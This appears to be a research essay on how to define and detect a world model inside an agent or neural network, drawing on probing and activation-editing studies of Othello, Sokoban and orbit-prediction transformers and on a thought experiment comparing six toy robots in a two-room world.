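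The partial ordering that Altair suggests in *World model* would fit such cases if one model ranked above another only when it did at least as well on every task that matters. Scoring each model with a single number would rank every pair, but someone would have to choose how much each task counts.

An average also needs weights for the states and actions. If the weights come from the agent's own behaviour, the average ignores mistakes about actions the agent never takes. A robot that always waits could then have a model that scores perfectly but is completely wrong about pushing.

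The choice of measure also affects what a model learns. Suppose a model can store only one probability that a push works, which it must use in both dry and damp rooms. The true probability is 1 in dry rooms and 0.3 in damp ones. If the data contain equal numbers of pushes in each, maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, gives 0.65. But if the robot will push only in damp rooms, 0.3 is exactly right for every decision it will face. Grimm and colleagues prove in general that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They also compared the two methods using models of limited capacity on two small grid tasks and a pole-balancing task. Planning with value-equivalent models generally worked better, and the advantage was especially clear on the grid tasks when capacity was tightest.

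### Models for a set of questions

These examples suggest that a model is always a model for some set of questions. With the ε-transducer, one can answer every question about what the agent will observe, whatever actions it takes. Bisimulation also preserves the answers to questions about hidden states that the agent could never check. Value equivalence covers questions about how well certain policies will do. Even the full transition function covers only the states that someone chose to list. For example, the table for the damp door doesn't include whether the hinges are rusting.

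By this standard, even a stone has an adequate model of the door if the only question is how much battery "always wait" uses. One could object that this makes it too easy to have a model, but the claim about the stone is weak, and stating the question makes that clear. Adding questions to the set strengthens the claim, because a model that is adequate for the larger set is also adequate for the smaller one. When neither of two sets includes the other, as with questions about openings and questions about jams, an agent can have a good model for either one and a useless model for the other.

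## Finding a model in an agent's internal states

Suppose one robot uses the transition function to plan its actions at the swollen door, while another looks up the first robot's actions in a list that covers many goals and every history of up to 20 steps. The two robots have the same policy for those goals and histories, so any procedure that takes only a policy as input, like that of Richens and colleagues, must return the same result for both within those limits.

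A list of the right action for every history and goal would be huge, since there are about 268 million possible histories of exactly 20 steps from a closed door alone. An agent with a small memory can't rely on such a list. But memory size is an internal fact about the agent, and a small memory doesn't prove that the agent plans. For example, when the goal concerns "at most k" or "more than k" successes in 10 trials, the robot can choose the right first action every time by following the rule "push if k is at least 3", without predicting anything.

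Someone who opens up the robots can tell them apart. If an engineer changes the door's probability of opening in the planner's memory from 0.3 to 0.9, the planner's answers to thousands of goals all change to suit a door that nearly always opens. The other robot has no such number, so the engineer would have to rewrite its answers one at a time. Neural networks are harder to inspect because nobody has labelled the numbers inside them.

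### What philosophers ask of an inner map

One popular account in philosophy treats an inner model as a kind of map. Relations between the map's parts must match relations between things in the world. Place cells in a rat's brain are a standard example. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the links between cells match the layout of the surroundings. William Ramsey and Nicholas Shea both developed versions of this account, and Williams (2025) applies it to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*

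The animal must also use the correspondence. Williams, following Shea, asks whether later processing responds to the inner relations. The shades of neurons might match some pattern in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Williams also asks whether the animal's success depends on the match. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't help explain anything the frog does well. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, call the similarity a "fuel of success" and analyse it in terms of interventions. Roughly, if someone made the map less accurate, the animal should do worse. They also distinguish maps from detectors, such as a bumper switch that closes on contact.

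Finally, a model can be wrong. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* (2021) argues that a structure can't misrepresent on its own, because it either works or doesn't. Error becomes possible when an organism's success depends on how closely the structure resembles its target. Errors are useful evidence of a model because each wrong model leads to particular mistakes. Suppose a robot still represents a door's chance of opening on each push as 0.7, but the door now opens on 30% of pushes. Asked whether "at most k" or "more than k" openings are likelier in 10 pushes, the robot will choose wrongly when k is 3, 4, 5 or 6, and correctly for every other k.

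Each condition can be tested experimentally. To test for correspondence, researchers train a simple function, called a probe, to predict some fact about the world from a network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it processes an input). To test for use, they change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. To test for error, they look for the mistakes that a suspected model would cause.

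### Why a correspondence is easy to find

The main difficulty is that any collection of things can have any given structure, provided there are the right number of them. The mathematician Max Newman pointed this out in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), a reply to Bertrand Russell's argument that we know only the structure of the external world. For example, we can pair four books with the four states of the damp door, and say that one book is related to another whenever the door can go from the first book's state to the second's. The books then have the same structure as the door.

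Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of this argument. Knowing a structure can mean knowing only that some suitable relations exist, which amounts to knowing how many things there are, or it can mean knowing the structure of particular relations, which is far from trivial. This suggests that anyone looking for an inner model should choose the relation in advance, such as "the state that follows this one after this input". The books fail the test for that relation because no book ever turns into another.

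In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even the order of events is too weak a constraint if an observer may group physical states freely. Suppose a door is closed, open, open and closed on four successive days, and a stone on the floor changes slightly each day. If we call the stone's first and fourth conditions "closed" and its second and third "open", it goes through the same sequence as the door. The usual reply is that this grouping covers only what actually happened. If the robot hadn't pushed on the second day, the door would have stayed closed, but the stone would still have been in the condition we labelled "open". So a good correspondence must also hold for inputs the observer didn't consider when setting it up.

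Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build a similar restriction into their definition of a world model. It requires two functions, g and φ, such that

g(activations) = φ(world)

where φ simplifies the world, as the floor plan does for the robot vacuum cleaner's living room. Both functions must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise one could apply any function to the activations and call the result a model. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases:

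| Condition | Requirement | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| learned | no equally simple function reads the model straight from the input | a network whose input already states the robot's position |
| emergent | no simple function reads it from the output | a network whose task is to report the position |
| causal | some aspect of the output depends on it | a position stored where later processing ignores it |

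The "learned" condition can exclude a representation of a whole system even when the network's input consists of readings of only one quantity. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens implies that, for many smooth systems with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the whole state. A network that receives a long run of such readings may therefore represent the whole state merely because its input already did.

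Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate the causal condition with a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when researchers held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron doesn't determine which character comes next, so it is only a partial model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system is a local model, which works for some kinds of input and has no role in others.

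### Boards and beliefs inside sequence predictors

The best-known early experiment used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "C5, D6", and the network learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

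A stored list couldn't explain this. The researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, trained another network without any of the games that began with it, and then tested the network on that missing quarter. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They next trained probes to infer from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe, a small two-layer network, misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when applied to a network with random weights. Finally, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different disc on one square, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that could occur in a game, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. In 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and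 2.59.

Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, never got below a 20% error rate in that study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well when trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of colours, so a probe can fail because its designer chose the wrong variable. A probe for colour also has to account for whose turn it is, because the same black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next.

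Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on strings of symbols from a random process with three hidden states, then probed it for belief states. An ideal observer's beliefs about the hidden state are points in a triangle, and computational mechanics predicts that these points form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced that fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal collapsed to a single point.

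In a second process, some different belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. The network kept these states distinct, although its training didn't reward doing so. Distances between its activations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). However, the network doesn't seem to follow the ideal observer's steps. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), its middle stages contain a different fractal, and only its final stage matches the ideal beliefs. The middle-stage fractal comes from adding up contributions from past symbols, with more distant symbols weighted less.

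Probes can also leave it unclear what a model represents. Williams discusses language models in which activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. This resemblance might be a side effect if the statistics of colour words in text already have the same arrangement and the network uses only those statistics. Whether a network represents the world or the text depends partly on the task it was trained for. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people kept writing "Warsaw" for a while, a network that still answered "Warsaw" would predict the text correctly but be wrong about Poland, so one has to know whether its training rewarded predicting text or being right about the world.

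### A plan inside a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that, unlike those above, acts on an environment. It plays Sokoban, in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze and a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from rewards, without being given an explicit model. Its internal state is arranged in a grid like the board, with 32 activations per square in each of three layers.

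The researchers looked for two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either could be "never". Their smallest probes had only 160 parameters, and they predicted both facts far better than probes given the board itself. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded directions predicted its later actions better.

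They then built levels with a short and a long solution and edited the activations to make the agent take the long one. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with edits of similar size in random directions for comparison.

| Layer | Agent's own route: probe's direction | Random direction | Box's route: probe's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
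| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the agent uses its arrows. But the arrows represent what the agent will do, so they are a plan, not a transition function. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, come closer to finding a transition function. They partly worked out the algorithm of another Sokoban network that also learned without an explicit model. Some of its connections encode how each action changes a position, and the network uses them to extend routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. If a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so the network can switch to another route. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these connections as part of a learned transition model. This network, which nobody designed to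 plan, therefore appears to contain something like a consulted model.

Bush and colleagues suppressed the short route again at every step, so their edits may have worked partly by continually blocking that route rather than by changing the agent's plan. Their examples of plans that changed after an edit are evidence against this, but a single edit would be a cleaner test.

### Changing a state once and letting it run

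Several papers from August and September 2026 call for tests of that kind. Engineers built the networks in these papers to predict the future, so the existence of a predictive model is not in question. The tests would show whether a particular internal variable works as part of that model. *RolloutFaith* (2026) points out that existing tests check what a network encodes or how its outputs respond to outside changes, but don't alter an internal state once and then follow the network's own predictions.

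A single edit to an agent's memory can test its state representation and transition function together. Suppose a robot's memory contains a variable that a probe reads as "closed". An engineer changes it to "open", covers the robot's sensors and has the robot imagine what happens next. If the variable is part of a working model, the robot should predict an open door after an imagined push and a closed one after an imagined wait. If the edit has changed only what the probe reads, it will not affect the robot's predictions.

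*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for such tests. An edit to the internal state must start the intended sequence of predictions, and the result must differ from the results of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at another target. The comparison with an edit aimed at another target matters because any large disturbance may change a network's behaviour.

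Even a successful edit may not show that a network contains a smaller model. *Compact but Moving* (2026) separates four claims that are easy to confuse: that a few directions are enough to make an edit, that a few are enough to carry its effect forward, that later predictions are sensitive to only a few, and that a few variables form a closed state. Variables form a closed state if their next values don't depend on the rest of the network. Only this last property would make the variables a smaller model in the sense of a homomorphism.

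### Mistakes that show which model a network has

A network can predict well with a wrong model, or with several. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, with R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its answers. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and falls with the square of the distance. The program instead found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended only on a cosine of a cosine of one mass. The same search found Newton's law every time for a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

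Their general method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a network extrapolates. The researchers create many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state, such as predicting a yes or no assigned at random to each Othello board. They train the network briefly on each task and test it on new inputs. The network should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different answers when the boards differ. Each of these behaviors is scored separately, and a perfect score is 1.

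A transformer trained on Othello game records had about the same first score as an untrained one (0.703 against 0.708) but a lower second score (0.624 against 0.843). In a simpler recurrent network, training raised the first score from 0.228 to 0.632 and lowered the second from 0.990 to 0.797. Training had therefore made both networks merge different boards. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the board, many of the boards they drew were wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seem to group boards by their legal moves, which is all that their original task required.

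Both this result and the earlier Othello result are compatible with a network that represents most of the board but is less accurate on squares that don't affect the next move. An error rate of 1.7% per square means about one wrong square per board. If the errors were independent, only about a third of boards would be entirely correct. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg likewise accept that the 2022 network has a model of the board but also relies on brittle shortcuts.

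The test also measures how a network learns, which Vafa and colleagues distinguish from what its fixed activations encode. Further training changes the network, which may come to rely on a shortcut even when a better representation is available. A bad score therefore shows that the network doesn't readily use the true state when learning new tasks. That matters to anyone who wants to adapt it, but its original activations could still encode the state.

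*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the planetary failure. Vafa's network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing at the start of training indicated that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. A linear probe could recover positions only roughly (R² of about 0.86), and gravity is hard to compute without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions it received.

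| Past positions the network sees | Fit of a probe for force (R²) | Fit of a probe for the ellipse's shape (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by forces. The network with a long context appears to fit an ellipse and continue it, while the one with a short context appears to compute the force. The ellipse-fitting network made better long-range predictions because its method is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would work better in unfamiliar situations.

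The two suspected models would lead to different mistakes. If something knocked a planet into a new orbit, a network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions should make errors until most of those positions came from the new orbit, while a network that computes forces from two positions should recover almost at once. This test would be useful because Liu and colleagues' evidence about what is inside the networks comes only from probes, and a fit of 0.9 for the supposedly absent model is fairly high.

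### Is the model in the network or in the probe?

Richens and colleagues object that methods of this kind can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together. In Othello, for example, a short program can work out the board from a list of moves, so a powerful enough probe could recover the board from a network that merely copied its input.

The controls in these experiments test whether the probe, rather than the network, does the computation. Li, Hopkins and colleagues compared their trained network with a random one, which also preserves some information about the moves. If the probe did all the computation, it should have done about as well on both. Bush and colleagues gave probes the board itself instead of the network's internal states, and probes with 160 parameters have little capacity to solve Sokoban puzzles on their own. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg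 suggest a similar comparison in which a random function replaces the first part of the network.

A simple probe can miss a model that is present, because "simple" usually means linear and a network needn't store its model linearly. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that language models encode some of their numerical predictions along curved surfaces, for which linear probes and edits are often inadequate. A negative result from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model is absent.

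*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) replies more generally that probes and interventions are tools for human investigators, and that the system's own model exists without them, in a form people can't read. This is correct. The greenhouse controller's three marks, for example, stood for chances of frost whether or not anyone had the key. But someone who doesn't yet know whether a system has a model needs controls to be sure that the key only translates the system's states and adds no information of its own. The policy-based procedure of Richens and colleagues has an advantage here because it is the same for every agent and environment that meets their assumptions, so it can't contain facts about one particular door.

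### Does testing by intervention assume a causal model?

Richens and colleagues also raise a subtler objection in a footnote. If an agent adapts its behaviour consistently after an edit to its supposed world model, this counts as evidence that it has the model. Richens and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions. But Richens and Everitt's theorem shows that an agent that performs well under enough interventions must have a causal model, so using this consistency to prove that the agent has a world model risks circular reasoning.

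One reply is that experimenters measure consistency and don't have to assume it, because the hypothesis can fail the test. The edits to the box's route worked 56% of the time in the Sokoban agent's first layer and 81% in its third, and they could have failed altogether. Williams describes an experiment in which researchers changed a language model's activations by adding a vector meant to turn countries into their capitals, which had no effect in 37% of cases.

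An intervention in the 2024 theorem changes the environment, and the agent must work out the consequences, whereas in these experiments the researcher changes the agent's record of the present state. To respond correctly to a flipped Othello disc, a network only needs to apply the usual rule for legal moves to the altered board. It doesn't need to represent what would happen if the rules changed or if someone moved a disc by hand. A correct response therefore requires much less than the full causal model that the theorem recovers, and it also proves less.

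The objection does apply to a researcher who searches a network for any edit that produces the desired behaviour, then cites that behaviour as evidence of a model. With enough activations, some edit will probably work. Li, Hopkins and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they adjusted activations to change the probe's output and only then looked at the moves. They did report the starting layer that gave the best results, so their results may still reflect a little selection. Choosing the edit on one set of positions and testing it on another would remove this effect.

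The researcher still needs a model of the environment to decide which behaviour would be consistent with an intervention. Someone who didn't know the rules of Othello couldn't have worked out which moves should follow from a flipped disc. Interventions can therefore confirm that an agent uses a model the researcher already has in mind, but they are poorly suited to finding one nobody has thought of. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probes have the same limitation, because the researcher has to know in advance what to look for.

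## What a general definition would have to include

Cifuentes set out to find a more general definition of a world model, but as of early December 2026, neither Cifuentes nor Dovetail appears to have published one. Cifuentes's February 2026 paper kept Richens and colleagues' definition. For many agents, the existing criteria give different answers about whether the agent contains a world model.

### Six robots in two rooms

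Suppose a world has two rooms, A and B, and a robot always sees which one it is in. The action "switch" moves it to the other room with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The action "stay" always leaves it where it is. Six robots could live there:

- The **idle robot** always stays.
- The **random robot** tosses a coin to choose each action.
- The **table robot** looks up its actions in a stored list, which holds the best action for every goal of depth up to 21 at every stage.
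- The **sound planner** stores the number 0.7, uses it to work out the chance of success that each action leaves open, and takes the best action.
- The **misinformed planner** works in the same way but stores 0.4.
- The **faulty planner** stores 0.7 and does the same calculations, but a bug makes it take the action with the lowest chance of success.

The table below applies four criteria to the robots. A robot meets the homomorphism criterion if some part of it has its own rule for what follows each action that matches the world's rule. It meets the belief-map criterion if an observer can assign beliefs to its internal states that change as correct inference requires. It meets the last criterion if a simple reading of some internal variable gives the chance that "switch" works, and changing that variable changes the robot's choices accordingly.

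To recover this information from the policy, the observer starts the robot in room B and gives it a goal involving ten attempts to switch in room A. If the robot's first action is "stay", it must then succeed at most k times. If its first action is "switch", it must succeed more than k times. The observer finds the lowest k at which the robot stays and divides it by ten to estimate the probability that a switch in room A succeeds.

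| Robot | Homomorphism that keeps the rooms apart | Recovery from the policy | Consistent belief map | Decodable state that guides action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | no | no, gives 0 | yes, one fixed belief | no |
| random | no | no, gives 1 | yes, one fixed belief | no |
| table | no | yes, gives 0.7 | yes | only one goal at a time |
| sound planner | yes | yes, gives 0.7 | yes | yes, gives 0.7 |
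| misinformed planner | no | no, gives 0.4 | yes | guides action but gives 0.4 |
| faulty planner | yes | no, gives 0 | yes | yes, gives 0.7 |

### Why the criteria disagree

A homomorphism may merge states, so it could merge the two rooms in this world. That would leave a single state that never changes, which any unchanging part of a robot matches perfectly. All six robots would then pass, so the test in the table requires the rooms to stay separate. The matching part must then go from either room to the other with probability exactly 0.7. The table robot has no such part. It tracks the current room through its sensors, but nothing in it predicts the next one. According to Dovetail's note *World model*, a model should be the same type of object as the world. The two-room world turns a room and an action into a next room, while the robot's table turns a goal and a history into an action.

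The table robot passes the recovery test because the test concerns only what the robot's choices imply. The chance of more than six successes in ten attempts is 0.65, and the chance of more than seven is 0.38, so a robot that picks the likelier alternative first stays at k = 7. The misinformed planner first stays at k = 4, so the procedure recovers its false belief.

The faulty planner stays for every k from 0 to 6 and switches from 7 onwards, so the procedure returns 0. An observer who looked for a change in either direction would find it at 7 and get the right answer. The information is in the policy, and the procedure misses it only because the procedure is designed for a robot that is good at pursuing its goals. Whether a policy "contains" a model therefore depends partly on which ways of reading it we allow.

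The results for the idle and random robots are uninformative, because they would be the same if "switch" worked one time in a hundred. The idle robot always stays, so it stays at k = 0. The random robot has no preference at any k, and Cifuentes's rule for agents that act at random breaks such ties in favour of the largest k, which gives ten out of ten.

Every robot satisfies the belief-map criterion. An observer can assign each of the four robots that keep track of the room the belief that it is where it last saw itself. The idle and random robots have only one internal state each, so the observer has to assign each a single belief, such as "A or B". The idle robot is what Virgo and colleagues call a doorstop. If it starts in room A, even the more definite belief "A" stays true, because the robot never leaves.

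This criterion also does not constrain which belief about the 0.7 an observer assigns to a robot. Bayes' rule never changes a belief that is already certain, unless something happens that the belief rules out. An observer can therefore say that any of the six robots is certain that "switch" works 70% of the time, or 40%, and no sequence of successes and failures will make that assignment inconsistent.

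The table robot's result in the last column is less obvious. For the ten-attempt goals, it answers "switch" at seven values of k, from 0 to 6. Counting these entries and dividing by ten gives 0.7, so even a linear probe could read the probability from the table. An engineer could then flip the entries for k = 4, 5 and 6 to make the reading 0.4. But the robot's answers about eight or nine attempts would still fit a world where "switch" works 70% of the time, whereas the sound planner's answers would all change with its one number. So requiring that a state "guides action" separates a table from a planner only if the state has to guide every choice that depends on it.

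### The target, the boundary and the map

A definition has to name the part or aspect of the world that the agent is supposed to model. For Richens and colleagues, this is the transition function. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) instead requires a non-trivial recovery of the hidden variables that generate the data. In the two-room world, the robot always sees which room it is in, so nothing about its present state is hidden, but it may still not know how often "switch" works.

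A general definition would also have to specify what counts as part of the agent. Suppose the sound planner has no stored number but reads "0.7" from a sign on the wall before each decision. Whether the robot contains a model then depends on whether the sign counts as part of the robot or part of the room. The same question comes up with agents built from language models, which often keep notes in external files. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) counts whatever information the agent maintains about its task and environment as its world model, and recommends an external version that developers can inspect.

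The definition has to specify which variables inside the boundary carry the model. In a planner, this may be one memory cell. Li and colleagues note in an appendix to their definition of a world model that several layers of a transformer may read from and write to the same model, so a researcher may have to edit several layers at once.

Most of the difficulty is in the map from those variables to the target. A probe that ignores the robot and always outputs 0.7 is perfectly accurate in this world, so the map's output has to depend on the robot. But dependence isn't enough, because a probe can also correct an agent's errors. If researchers built many misinformed planners for worlds with different probabilities, and each planner's number was 0.3 too low, a linear probe trained on these planners would learn to add 0.3 and always give the right answer. The planners would still make bad choices,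 because they act on the uncorrected number.

Researchers can catch this mistake by checking the reading against what the robot does. A planner that prefers "at most 4" successes to "more than 4" doesn't act as if "switch" works 70% of the time, whatever the probe outputs. So how the agent uses a variable is evidence about what the variable means, and a definition that ignores use has to determine the meaning another way.

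### Questions and errors

As the damp door showed, a model is good only for some set of questions. *Physical AI* (2026) describes world models as compact descriptions that one can query about how an environment may change, and it gives the example of a drawer. A representation used to decide whether the drawer will open can leave out the drawer's texture but must allow for a closed latch. Similarly, a state good enough to rank one policy's actions may not help estimate forces.

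In the two-room world, a badly chosen question can hide the misinformed planner's mistake. Suppose a robot starts in room A and tries to switch rooms at every step.

| Steps | True chance of being in room B | Misinformed planner's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Someone who tested only predictions ten steps ahead would rate this planner's model as almost perfect, because by then it hardly matters where the robot started or how often "switch" works. But the planner expects four of the ten attempts to succeed, while the true average is seven, because the model's errors add up when successes are counted. A limit on error, such as the ε of Richens and colleagues, is therefore incomplete without a list of the questions it applies to.

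The transition function is enough to answer "what if" questions about the future, such as "What if I switch now?", but it may not be enough for questions about a past that didn't happen, such as "What if I had done otherwise?" The two doors with hidden catches were an example of this.

Suppose a robot switches from A to B, then tries to switch back and fails. If it had stayed in A first, would switching to B on the second step have worked? If one lock controls both directions, the switch would have failed. If each direction has its own lock, it would have worked with probability 0.7 if the locks stick independently, and with certainty if they never stick on the same step. Even the sound planner cannot tell which of these is true. If a definition of a world model includes such questions, an exact transition function no longer guarantees a complete model. If the definition excludes them, it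 should say so, because descriptions of world models often use "counterfactual" both for these questions and for those a transition function can answer.

### Use, trivial cases and the cost of extraction

The faulty planner uses its model, but badly. Changing its stored number from 0.7 to 0.4 makes its choices reverse at k = 4 instead of k = 7. If a different bug made the planner discard the result of every calculation and always return "stay", the number would have no effect, and from outside nobody could tell the planner from the idle robot. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* counts a record as part of the world model when the agent "can use" it to choose, check or revise later actions. It isn't clear whether the number would count under this second bug, since the planner couldn't use it as written but could after a one-line repair.

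The trivial cases discussed so far are a part that never changes, a belief that never changes, and a probe that ignores the agent. Li and colleagues also exclude models that a simple function could read directly from the agent's input, which helps identify what training contributed. For example, raw counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough linear models of geography and social relations, so finding such a model inside a language network doesn't show that the network built it.

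However, this condition seems too strict as a test of what an agent contains. Suppose a robot receives a record of its past attempts as input and keeps a running count of how many worked. The count is a linear function of the input, so it would fail the condition for linear maps. Most people would still say the robot has learned how often "switch" works.

A related problem is that the person extracting a model may supply most of its information. If an observer follows the random robot for 1,000 attempts to switch and counts the successes, the observer will typically get within about 0.015 of the true probability, even though the robot contains no information about it. The observer has used the robot to measure the world, so the map from an agent to a model shouldn't use observations of the world. Richens and colleagues meet this requirement because their procedure uses only what the agent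 would do.

Calculation can also supply what a robot's memory lacks. Suppose the memory holds complete mechanical drawings of the lock but not the number 0.7. The drawings determine the number in principle, but an engineer would have to simulate the lock thousands of times to get it, and trying the real lock might be quicker. Li and colleagues would exclude such cases because they require a simple map, but they admit that "simple" is easier to define for functions of a network's activations than for functions of the real world. For the latter, they count a function as simple if a person can readily understand it.

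A fixed limit on complexity is somewhat arbitrary. It may work better to compare the effort of getting the answers from the agent with the effort of getting them without it. If the two are about equal, the agent has contributed little. By this standard, the sound planner contributes a great deal, since reading one memory cell replaces hundreds of attempts.

The work required by a policy-based procedure includes answering the observer's questions. A planner works out its answers itself from its stored probability. The table robot's answers were prepared in advance, so whoever wrote the table did the modelling.

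### A candidate definition

The following candidate combines the definitions discussed so far. Nobody has yet proved a theorem about it, and it is better seen as a template to fill in than as a finished definition.

Choose a boundary around the agent, a target, a set of questions about the target, a way to measure error, and a class of permitted maps. The agent **encodes** a model of the target, with error ε, if some permitted map turns the agent's internal variables into answers to all the questions, the answers are wrong by at most ε, and three conditions hold:

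1. The map doesn't consult the target, and someone fixed it without using the correct answers for this agent's world.
2. The answers depend on the internal variables, so that some other values would give different answers.
3. Getting the answers through the map costs less than getting equally good answers without the agent.

Suppose we change the variables so that the map gives different answers. The agent also **uses** the model if, on every task where those answers matter, its choices change in the way its method of choosing requires.

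On the single question of how often "switch" works, the sound planner and the faulty planner both encode and use a model with no error. The misinformed planner encodes and uses one with an error of 0.3. The table robot encodes a model but doesn't use one. Its answers about ten attempts would be the same for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so on those goals alone its error could be as large as about 0.06. The idle and random robots don't encode a model.

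The condition about use is the hardest to apply. An engineer knows how these planners choose their actions and can work out how changing the stored number should affect those actions. But researchers usually have to assume that a neural network chooses sensibly, so they would misjudge one that resembled the faulty planner. The third condition makes the verdict depend on what other sources of information are available. If someone published the lock's success rate, reading it from the planner would no longer save any effort, and the planner would no longer count as encoding a model, although nothing inside it had changed. To avoid this, the definition would have to use a fixed baseline for comparison, such as the effort of measuring the world directly.

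Earlier definitions fill in the form as follows:

| Item | Richens and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Virgo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| target | the transition function | a simplified state of the world | the environment's state |
| boundary | whatever produces the policy | a network, divided at some layer | chosen by the observer |
| internal variables | none named, only the policy | activations | all internal states |
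| map | one procedure for every agent | a simple function, usually fitted to data | beliefs read from a regulating set |
| questions | how likely is each next state after each action? | what is the state now? | which states are possible now? |
| error | at most ε per probability | depends on the context | beliefs may be vague but not false |
| use | not required | required for a "causal" model | not required |
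| trivial cases | excluded by requiring competence | excluded by separate conditions | allowed |
| cost of extraction | no limit | limited by the class of functions | no limit |

Li and colleagues give the most complete treatment of use, trivial cases and how much computation a reading may take, but they consider only questions about the present state. They also tolerate error, accepting that a reading much better than chance, though far from perfect, can be reasonable evidence that a network does more than memorize surface statistics. Grimm and colleagues are the most explicit about questions, since their definition starts from a chosen set of policies and functions. However, their model is a separate program that a planner uses, so they don't need to say where in an agent it is.

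### Three recent proposals

Most recent proposals for a general definition come from researchers who build world models. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as a generative model that takes a state and an action and produces possible next states. The agent runs this model on its own estimate of the state to simulate several plans, and a separate critic scores the results against the agent's goal. The paper treats a world model as a sandbox for thought experiments and excludes video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which produce a fixed sequence and don't let anyone try a different action.

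All three planners have a world model in this sense. The faulty planner has one despite its bug, because the bug is in the critic, which is separate from the model. The table robot has no world model, because no part of it simulates anything. These results match most people's intuitions about the six robots quite well.

But the definition sets no limit on error, so the misinformed planner qualifies just as the sound one does. In practice the errors can be large. *PAN 2* (2026), which builds on this work, tested whether several models could faithfully simulate a given plan. The best carried out 75.1% of the steps but completed only 34.0% of the plans, and the worst completed 4.0% of the plans. Xing and colleagues also want their models to cover counterfactual worlds, but a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state isn't enough to answer the question about the two locks.

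*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single definition with three levels. A predictor makes one-step forecasts. A simulator chains these into longer forecasts, which must stay usable over many steps, respond sensibly to changes in the actions, and obey the laws of the domain, such as physics or the rules of a computer program. An evolver also revises its model when its predictions keep failing.

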